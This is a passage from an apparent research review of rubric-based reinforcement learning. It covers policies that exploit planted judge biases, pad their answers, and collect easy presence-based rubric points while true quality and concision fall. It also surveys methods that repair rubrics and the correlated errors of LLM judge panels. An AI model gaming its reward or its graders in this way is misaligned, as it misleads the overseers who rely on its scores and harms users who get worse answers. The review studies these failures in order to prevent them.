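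Once the policy had found a bias, the share of responses with the favoured feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. Layout was the exception, probably because it was hard for the model to produce. Even when directly asked, the model managed it only 66% of the time. The exploits also reduced real performance. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

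These speeds may not apply to behaviour the judge ignores. A planted bias rewards the bad behaviour directly, whereas understaffing the night shift raises the score only by improving something the judge does score.

### The same judges without the rubric

For the omission test, Mahmoud and colleagues mostly used the medical policy they trained with the strong verifier, because that verifier made fewer grading errors. The panel compared this policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same models judged both times, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal.

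Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. These are the averages:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

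During training, the policy learned to include more in its answers, which grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 even though their length was capped. The rubrics encouraged this by putting 90.2% of their weight on presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, and only 8.6% on absence-based criteria, which it meets by avoiding something. The share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

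Medical disclaimers are a clear example. Before training, the policy met 25.6% of the criteria that required them. Afterwards it met 60.4%, the largest gain of any category, yet the judges rated its answers as slightly less safe.

The scores fell, as the theorem on unmentioned attributes predicts, but by less than it predicts. Even concision, which fell furthest, ended well above the minimum score of 1. The length cap and a small penalty for moving away from the starting model may have limited the damage.

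The researchers' rubric-based measurements showed no sign of a problem. The exploitation rate didn't rise in this run, and the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.32. Mahmoud and colleagues also devised the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and calculated how much less likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric. Training should shrink this gap as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them.

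The gap is good at detecting verifier failure. Under the weak verifiers, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the strong medical run, it kept shrinking to the end, even though the judges preferred the untrained model when they had no rubric. This makes sense because a policy can fully learn a rubric and still neglect whatever the rubric omits.

### Why it is harder to list what to avoid

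A reference answer shows a rubric writer what a good answer contains, but not what mistakes other answers might make. For example, a good hospital plan might contain a night rota, a budget and a target for waiting times, each of which suggests a criterion. Nothing in it would show the rubric writer that another plan might count the same nurse on two wards. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write "pitfall" items for their rubrics, and removing these items left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that writing useful pitfalls requires predicting how a particular model will fail, which often takes human intuition and expertise.

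Viswanathan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having models of different sizes answer each instruction, then asking another model to list the ways those answers could fail. This reveals some mistakes before anyone writes the checklist. But training changes which mistakes are common. For example, a model that used to write short answers may start padding them once the rubric rewards completeness.

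Absence is also harder to check than presence. A verifier can confirm that a plan mentions sickness cover by finding one sentence, but to confirm that the plan contains no false statements, it has to read the whole plan and know whether each claim is true.

### Alternative explanations

The judges in the omission test had general instructions but no rubric for the particular question. They were to rate five qualities and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of errors rather than their share. An answer with one false claim out of ten would score about 5 out of 7, while an answer with three false claims out of thirty would score about 3, although both are 90% accurate.

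Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers meeting more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but not a higher share of false claims. The fall in factual correctness may therefore come mainly from longer answers. Two extra false statements about medicine are still a harm to a patient, but the score isn't evidence that the policy became more likely to get any given claim wrong.

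The judges were also all language models. Medical and science experts had checked how well the panel applied rubrics, but nobody checked whether people shared its preference for the untrained model's answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination of subject and verifier only once, and they call their evidence about the cause correlational. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) later repeated the result and tested the cause more directly. They used the same medical data and the same instructions for judging without a rubric, but a different training verifier. Their trained policy won only 10.6% of comparisons with its untrained version. When they changed the reward to penalize unnecessary or false sentences, the figure rose to 68.0%. This is good evidence that the missing penalty caused much of the loss, although the judges' instructions emphasize the same qualities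 that the new reward targets.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal across three training runs at each of two model sizes. It also scores answers on criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. This test depends less on a judge's general preferences. In medical runs with Qwen3-4B, the score on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' separate criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

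Most of this damage came early. When the researchers retrained the medical policies and checked them during training, the physicians' score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps, then more slowly to 23.8. But in the four-attribute example, most of the loss came near the end of optimization. Stopping training a little early may therefore protect less than that example suggests.

The reversal doesn't occur in every subject. The same researchers had two models compare trained and untrained answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each preferred the untrained model:

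| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated rubric training as an improvement for writing and, less clearly, for dialogue. In science they disagreed almost completely, so a result from a single judge without a rubric may depend heavily on which model is used. Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training with one set of medical rubrics cut the average answer from 683 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 364.

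The size of the loss varies even within medicine. Mahmoud and colleagues' trained policy lost 0.24 points of overall quality on HealthBench prompts, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. The prompts themselves may explain the smaller loss, since the policy's answers to them became 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times on the original prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's own rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on absence-based criteria, but this can't explain the difference because the policy had not trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't see them.

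HealthBench scores also can't rule out that the rubric omitted something important. HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, with 76.1% of its weight on presence-based criteria, so a policy that learns to include more will tend to do well on it. The rising score under the strong verifier does show that the policy learned something other graders would credit.

Better verification also reduced the damage to qualities that the rubric barely covered. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak verifier and 0.95 under the strong one, and in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The rubrics were identical, so more than half of the damage under the weak verifiers came from poor grading, perhaps because a verifier that credits loose matches rewards a policy for mentioning everything. Poor grading may also explain some of the remaining loss, since the panel still rejected at least 15%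 of the strong verifier's new credits.

How the reward combines the criteria also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes that omissions explain the reversal, because combining the same criteria differently recovered part of the loss. With the usual weighted sum, the medical policy scored 26.0 on the physicians' criteria. It scored 34.9 when related criteria earned credit only if the answer met all of them, and 36.7 when the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score. Halving the length limit in training made answers 42% shorter, but the score was only 27.1, so length alone wasn't the problem.

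These results suggest that the incentive to collect easy points does harm. But the untrained model scored 54.1, so about 60% of the loss remained even when the judge scored the list as a whole. Omissions from the original rubrics may also matter, especially since no criterion forbade burying urgent advice under material nobody had asked for.

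## Training with rubrics that are repaired, varied or revised

Anyone who writes a fixed rubric has to guess what a policy will later exploit. Since 2025, several groups have tried to reduce this guesswork. Some use language models to look for gaps in a rubric before training, one group scores a different random part of the rubric at every step, and others rewrite the rubric as the policy changes. These methods can protect something the rubric omits only if they add a criterion for it. Methods that add no criteria can still make the existing ones harder to game, which is useful because lenient grading caused more than half of the damage in the runs with weak verifiers.

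### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have language models attack and repair a rubric before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, starts from a rubric that a model writes after reading only the question. In one example, the question is about the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris.

A round begins when an attacker model writes a complete answer intended to meet every criterion and still be bad, along with a description of the defect. Here the answer correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. A verifier grades the answer, and the attack continues only if the answer gets full marks. A quality judge then receives the question, the answer and the alleged defect, but not the rubric or the score, and decides whether the defect is real and does serious harm. If so, a repair model makes the smallest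 change to the rubric that would catch the defect, here a check on where Paris is. The verifier then grades the same answer again. The change stands only if the answer now loses marks and a reviewing model judges that the repair is justified and keeps the other valid criteria.

In the next round, the attacker targets the revised rubric and can consult a record of earlier attempts. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted repair.

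The Paris repair adds a missing consideration. In the paper's other example, a criterion about the meaning of convergence is so vague that a wrong definition passes, and the repair states the correct definition. This second kind of repair may be more common, since the average number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of test questions. The small increase doesn't prove this, though, because repairs can also merge or remove criteria.

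To measure the quality of the rubrics, Yang and colleagues used nine sets of paired answers in which one answer is better. Scores from the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.09% of the time on average, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method. They also tried weaker kinds of attack:

| What the attacker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the rubric stays as first written) | 70.11% |
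| Describes possible defects without writing an answer | 71.69% |
| Writes an answer that meets the rubric, with no deliberate defect | 72.80% |
| Writes a deliberately bad answer that meets the rubric | 77.09% |

Describing possible defects amounts to asking a model what its rubric has missed. This helped about as little as asking students to look over their lists again. It lowered accuracy on two of the nine sets, in one case from 74.67% to 69.08%. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs for unconfirmed defects can penalize good answers.

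Accuracy rose quickly over the first few rounds and then levelled off. More than half of the rubrics eventually went three rounds in a row without an accepted repair. The researchers call this convergence, but it shows only that the attacker could no longer find flaws that would be confirmed. In the main tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubric, attacked it, judged the defects, made the repairs and reviewed them. Only the pass-or-fail verifier was a different model. If Gemini doesn't recognize that four nurses can't do the work of ten, it is unlikely to write that attack, and if it wrote such a plan by accident, it would probably not confirm the defect. RubricArmor also worked when four other models were each used instead of Gemini, but each was still checking its own work.

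The requirement for full marks has another weakness, because an attacker that must pass every item never gives up a difficult criterion to meet several easy ones. A policy in training rarely meets every criterion, and it can gain by making this trade.

Yang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three small policies on 2,000 real user questions. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, and some of these measures come from judges that work without a rubric. The smallest policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training with the unrepaired rubrics and 24.3% after training with the repaired ones.

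They also tested the policies on HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench, whose physician-written criteria were not used to make the rubrics. Training with unrepaired rubrics lowered the smallest policy's score for communication quality from 46.6 to 45.2, while training with repaired rubrics raised it to 49.1. This suggests that the repairs protected a quality the original rubrics had neglected. But the training questions came from general chat, whereas judges without a rubric had preferred the untrained model after medical training. Nobody has yet tested RubricArmor in a setting where fixed rubrics did that much harm.

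### Telling excellent answers from good ones

The best competing method in those preference tests also revises rubrics before training, but it compares good answers instead of writing bad ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors near the top of the score range do most of the harm. Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the initial policy's answers, and so is true quality. Under ideal training, the policy's average true quality becomes

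$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

where *q*(*u*) is the true quality of answers with score *u*, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The exponential gives high scores far more influence than low ones. With β at 0.1, answers from what was the top-scoring tenth make up 63% of the trained policy's output, and answers from the bottom half make up less than 1%. A rubric could therefore grade poor answers almost at random without much effect. The harsh hospital plan, which meets every criterion and scores 1.0, is the kind of error that matters.

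The method collects answers from strong models, scores them with the current rubric and takes the top two. GPT-4.1 identifies what distinguishes these two answers and adds it to the rubric, then the process repeats. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to say that urgent imaging must confirm the diagnosis.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with several versions of the rubrics. The win rates below are against a stronger version of the same model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

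| How GPT-4.1 made the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Revised with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 29.1 |
| Revised with one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Revised with four pairs from a stronger model | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Revised with four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

Comparing two strong answers can add a missing consideration to a rubric if one answer addresses it and the other doesn't. But if no strong model's plan mentions the night staff, comparing the top two plans won't show GPT-4.1 that the rubric omits them. Strong answers also contain few of the mistakes a policy might learn. Revisions that introduced penalties or prohibitions came somewhat more often from the weaker model's pairs (56.5%) than from the stronger model's. Most rubrics put little weight on what to avoid, so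 comparing some mediocre answers too may be worthwhile.

When training ran for longer, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly. The most thoroughly revised rubrics delayed this decline considerably but did not prevent it. These rubrics were still poor at ranking good answers. On pairs of answers from a fairly strong model, they agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

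GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this so that differences between two models' preferences wouldn't obscure the effect of the revisions. However, anything GPT-4.1 ignores would be missing from both the rubrics and the verdicts. The HealthBench scores also rose, which is a partial check because physicians wrote those criteria.

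### Scoring a random part of the rubric

The method in *Rubric Dropout* keeps the rubric's wording but ignores a new random share of its criteria at each training step, usually 30% or 50%. It scores answers on the remaining criteria, always keeping at least three. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same selection, which the researchers call a shared mask. GRPO compares these answers with one another, so if each had its own mask, an answer could score higher just because its criteria were easier.

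Averaged over many masks, dropout shrinks every answer's lead over its group by the same factor, and GRPO's rescaling cancels that out. What changes is how much the lead varies from one mask to another. If the method drops each criterion independently with probability *f*, then

$$\text{variance of the lead}=f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2$$

where *a<sub>k</sub>* is the part of the lead that comes from criterion *k*. Suppose one answer leads by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. When half the criteria drop out, both lead by two points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Noise slows learning, so a trick that satisfies one criterion should spread more slowly than a general improvement. The researchers present this as an intuition and don't claim to have established it as the mechanism.

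None of this gives the night shift any weight. If no criterion mentions night staffing, no selection of criteria mentions it either.

Independent dropout works less well when a rubric contains near-duplicate criteria. If a hospital rubric states the waiting-time target in six wordings, dropping each criterion with 50% probability removes all six only 1.6% of the time, so at almost every step at least one copy rewards shorter waits. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which removes the whole target about half the time.

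The researchers trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, graded the policies on HealthBench-Hard after medical training and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, after science training. These are its scores for the largest model:

| Test | Criteria dropped | Highest score | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
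| HealthBench-Hard | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely raised the peak, but it slowed the decline that followed. Even with dropout, the ResearchQA score fell by more than 12 points. A developer who could tell when the policy had peaked could stop training there and gain almost as much without dropout.

The largest late gain on HealthBench-Hard was 3.0 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model, which averaged 26.2 with dropout and 23.2 without. When the researchers repeated the dropout run, it averaged 23.1, so the gain may be due to chance. The ResearchQA result looks more reliable, because both dropout rates helped at all three model sizes, by 2.1 to 7.0 points. Block dropout did better than independent dropout in all six comparisons, but the comparison with the largest difference used the repeat run that averaged 23.1.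 Dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to describe a good answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded with rubrics. Its rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics, so they could expose an omission if their writers had thought of the missing item. HealthBench-Hard shows some sign of this, as the largest model met 44.0% of the context-awareness criteria with 50% dropout and 31.3% without. But a consideration missing from both sets of rubrics would not have affected any score. Padding could be one such consideration, since late in science training every answer from the policy without dropout ran up to the length limit. The dropout policies kept more variety in their writing, but the researchers didn't have anyone compare the answers without a rubric, so the study can't show that dropout reduced the harm from omissions.

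### New criteria from the policy's own answers

Other groups add criteria during training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start with human-written rubrics. At each step they pair eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. They use another model, o3-mini, to find differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs of reward hacking, and turn them into weighted criteria. It then merges duplicates, which leaves about eight criteria, and the judge scores the answers on these and the original rubric.

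One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. An answer that also describes how calcium carbonate dissolves in acid gets the same full score as one that stops after the limewater test. Comparing the two answers can produce a criterion that penalises the digression.

o3-mini is instructed to use only the content of the answers, not its own knowledge. This ties the new criteria to things the policy does, but limits which problems o3-mini can detect. If the untrained model's hospital plan has ten nurses on nights and the current policy's plan has four, o3-mini could detect the cut even though the rubric's author never thought of it, but it would have no difference to detect if both plans had four. The untrained model should therefore be the better control for detecting a slow decline, since staffing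 may hardly change from one step to the next. The two controls gave similar results, but none of the tests checked for a slow decline.

Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a bound. They assume that true value is a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, and that the listed ones already have the right weights. Then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}}-g_{\text{rubric}}\rVert\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{omitted}}|w_i|$$

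Here *g*<sub>true</sub> is the change that training on true value would make to the policy at a given step, and *g*<sub>rubric</sub> is the change that training on the rubric makes. The square root measures how strongly the policy's answers respond to its parameters. Adding an omitted criterion to the rubric lowers the upper bound on the error, but the error itself can still grow. In the earlier example of accuracy, completeness and concision, adding completeness to the rubric halved the omitted weight but left readers worse off.

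The results on AlpacaEval, where a model compares answers without a rubric, were as follows:

| Training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus new criteria (control: untrained model) | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| The same, plus new criteria (control: previous step) | 55.0% | 30.4% |

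Rezaei and colleagues emphasize the rise from 46.4% to 55.0%, but the length-adjusted results are more informative about omissions. They show no gain from training on the human-written rubrics, which suggests that the policy won mostly by writing more. The new criteria brought a real but much smaller improvement of two or three points. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the new criteria raised accuracy from 36.2% to about 38%.

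Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used a similar approach to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports with citations. A model writes the initial rubric for each question after its own web search. At every training step, GPT-4.1 then reads all the policy's answers to the question and the material the policy found. It adds positive criteria that reward useful information missing from the rubric, and negative criteria that penalize bad habits, such as copying sources word for word so that the citations match perfectly.

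The searches let this method use considerations from outside the models' memory. For example, a policy planning a hospital might find a report on nurses' fatigue, which GPT-4.1 could turn into a criterion. Even without revision during training, rubrics that drew on a search did slightly better than rubrics from a model's memory, with an average of 56.7 across four benchmarks, against 55.6.

To keep the rubric short, Shao and colleagues delete any added criterion on which all the answers score the same, then keep those on which the scores vary most. A tied criterion gives GRPO no training signal, so deleting it does no harm at that step, but it could do harm later. If every plan understaffs the night shift, they all fail the criterion on night staffing, and the method removes it. The first plan to fix the problem then gets no credit for doing so unless GPT-4.1 happens to write the criterion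 again.

Training with evolving criteria scored up to 2 points higher on average than training with the initial search-based rubrics, and the gap widened as training went on. That fits the idea that a fixed rubric gets worse as the policy changes. However, the benchmarks all use rubrics that people wrote or checked, so they miss anything those people left out. When Shao and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 and the training judge with the small model that the policy had started from, training still improved scores by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 before. Either a small model can notice what is missing, or the benchmarks don't reward what a stronger model would notice.

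### Rewording criteria between stages

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, focus on judges that give credit for things an answer doesn't contain. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and used a model to delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. In one case, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after a stent operation. The rubric required the answer to ask where the patient lived, but the judge gave credit to an answer that only said guidelines vary by region.

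MetaRubric changes both the grading and the rubric. The judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Training runs in stages, and after each one MetaRubric gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most, within limits that stop an optional item from outweighing an essential one. It also rewrites ambiguous criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A rewrite takes effect only if it brings the judge into closer agreement with a panel of reference judges on held-out answers and a reviewer agrees that the requirement is still the same.

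The last condition means that MetaRubric, by design, does not add considerations missing from the rubric. It might stop a judge from accepting "flexible night rota" as proof of adequate staffing, but only if the rubric already has a criterion about staffing.

On PubMedQA, which asks yes-no-maybe questions about medical research, MetaRubric raised accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 points over GRPO with a static judge, depending on the model. Much of that gain seems possible without a changing rubric. Fan and Yoon also tested three other variants of the training algorithm, and for each model the best of these came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric on the same test.

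Fan and Yoon also trained a fresh model with the final rubric, keeping it fixed throughout. This recovered only 5.0% of MetaRubric's gain over the untrained model on HealthBench-Hard, and 20.7% on a test of dental X-rays. On HealthBench-Hard, the fresh model scored 9.0, lower than the 10.6 achieved with ordinary GRPO. These are single runs, but the result makes sense if each revision suits the mistakes the policy is making at the time. Similarly, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the right attributes to list depend on the current state of the world, so the best list at the end may be a poor one to start from.

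### Criteria against known tricks

An option that takes less work is to add the same few criteria to every rubric. He, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *AdvancedIF* when they trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. They observe that a policy can exploit particular criteria, so they add others to the reward to discourage this. *Rubric Dropout* describes the additions as a fixed set of negative criteria that penalize known failures.

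On the paper's benchmark of 1,645 prompts with rubrics written by experts, the trained model met every criterion 6.7 percentage points more often. That gain comes from the whole method, including a model trained to write rubrics and another trained to check them, so we can't tell from it what the extra criteria fixed.

Rezaei and colleagues' table gives a more direct comparison. Adding fixed general requirements, taken from Viswanathan and colleagues, lowered the raw win rate by 2 points but raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.0% to 30.3%, almost as much as adding new criteria at every step did. The reward that Ryu and colleagues used to discourage unnecessary and false sentences had an even larger effect in medicine. To limit padding, at least, a developer may not need to change the rubric during training.

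Padding is an easy case because it looks much the same in every answer and people already know about it. Understaffing the night shift is a flaw specific to hospital plans, and a general rule against padding won't prevent it.

### Who notices the missing item

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for a changing list depends on a person updating the proxy after every short step. Online elicitation and DR Tulu come closest to this schedule, because they revise the rubric at every step. That should be fast enough, since the planted biases in CHERRL mostly took about 100 steps to spread once the policy had found them, though in one set of medical runs most of the damage came within the first 50 steps. MetaRubric revises the rubric only at the end of a stage. RubricArmor and the method in *Chasing the Tail* finish before training starts, so they can't respond to anything the policy learns, though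 either could supply the initial rubric for a method that revises it during training.

The theorem assumes a person who knows how much true value depends on each attribute. In these experiments, a language model picks out what differs between answers, and the biggest difference may not be the most important. Two hospital plans may differ in a dozen visible ways, such as headings, tables and the number of options, and also in one line of the rota that matters more. A method that keeps the criteria with the most varied scores could easily keep the one about headings and drop the one about the rota. The model also sees only the text, so it can't tell from comparing two plans whether nurses will start to resign a year into the new rota.

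Frequent revision therefore does more to keep a rubric up to date than to reveal what the judge is missing. A developer could find some of these gaps by asking night nurses to compare a few plans from the current policy with plans from the untrained model. None of these studies did this during training, although it wouldn't take many comparisons. Checking 20 pairs every 50 steps in a 300-step run comes to 120 pairs.

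## Panels of judges and how independent they are

Revising a rubric helps only if a person or model notices what it lacks, and a single model may miss the same thing every time. With a panel, a consideration that one judge ignores may still affect another judge's score. A panel gives less protection the more often its judges miss the same things.

### The jury theorem and effective votes

The case for panels goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who analysed majority voting in 1785. Under his jury theorem, if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and jurors make their mistakes independently, a larger jury is more reliable and a large enough one is almost certain to be right. If independent judges are each right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time.

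This happens because when one independent judge makes a mistake, the others usually don't, and they outvote it. If all nine judges are wrong on the same cases, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than one judge.

Statisticians measure how much information correlated votes carry by comparing variances. If *k* votes each have variance σ² and the average correlation between pairs is *r*, the variance of their average is

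$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)r\bigr]$$

The average of *n* independent votes has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

To measure how independent judges are, researchers score each judge on each item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then average the correlations between all pairs of judges to get *r*. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if *r* is 0, and as one if *r* is 1. If *r* is 0.391, they count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

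The formula counts only errors against an answer key, so a panel can have many effective votes and still miss the same things as the people who wrote the key.

### Nine models, about two votes

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, a judge reads two sentences and says whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label was used as the correct answer. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three such datasets, plus 1,000 from RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers. The last column shows the panel's estimated accuracy if the judges' mistakes were independent.

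| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing an answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of the gap between the observed results and those expected under independence may arise because some items are harder than others. But a fine-grained adjustment for how much people disagreed about each item left about two-thirds or more of the gap on each of the three inference datasets.

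Comparing panels with the best single judge is a little unfair to panels, because nobody knows which judge is best without an answer key. But the cleverer ways of combining votes that Kohli tried also helped little. Giving more weight to accurate judges raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that estimates each judge's typical errors from the votes alone lowered it to 70.7%. Across all four tasks, the methods that worked consistently closed at most 11% of the gap.

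Using models from different companies also helped less than one might expect. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

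Larger panels don't solve the problem either. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on the same three inference tasks. A different panel of 32, which judged whether online comments were toxic, was worth only 1.68.

Li, Yu and Li also checked whether the judges' votes split the way people's opinions do. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and 40% don't, a unanimous panel hides the minority view. On the toxicity task, the 32 judges' votes matched the spread of human opinion about as closely as the votes of one or two randomly chosen people would.

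All these tasks have fixed answers, and most of them test whether judges misread sentences in the same way. None tests whether judges overlook the same considerations in a long plan, so applying the results to that question is an inference. Judges could vary more in what they overlook, just as the Seagate executives each missed different objectives. But the toxicity task, the closest of these to a question of values, had the fewest effective votes.

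### Shared errors in other tasks

Language models also make similar errors outside these panels. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Replacing weak judges with stronger ones may therefore improve each judge but make the panel's errors more similar.

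Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each use a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interview the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared error explains only part of the difference. Still, an applicant whose strengths these models overlook gains little from applying to more firms.

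Scoring against a rubric is closer to what a judge does in training. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language-model judges with two classifiers that return only a probability for each permitted answer. The two kinds of judge often made the same mistakes, although the researchers had expected such different designs to produce different ones. On a sample of 84 of the most confident errors made by one classifier, Jev, three language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. When they combined judges into juries that took the median score, no jury was reliably more accurate than its best member.

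Their tentative explanation is that the human raters followed conventions that the judges' rubrics didn't mention. On a set of essays by English learners, for example, the human labels were at level 4 or 5 in 36.3% of cases, but neither Jev nor any of the language models gave those levels in more than 4.2%. The other classifier did not fit this explanation well. If it is right, though, all the judges on a panel can miss the same conventions because they read the same rubric.

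### Panels that beat their best member

Panels have also produced good results. In 2024, Verga and colleagues introduced juries of models and compared a panel of three small models with GPT-4, then the usual judge. On questions with a reference answer, they measured agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On one dataset, the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4 scored 0.627. The panel also beat each of its members on two of the three datasets, though one member narrowly beat it on the third. Running all three models cost at most a seventh as much as running GPT-4.

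Part of this advantage came from the instructions given to GPT-4. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink the comparison with the reference answer, its agreement rose to 0.725, about the level of the weakest panel member.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study of product labels at Amazon, gives stronger support for panels. Its 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each, decided whether a product's description supported a claim about the product, such as its colour. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. It was still right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

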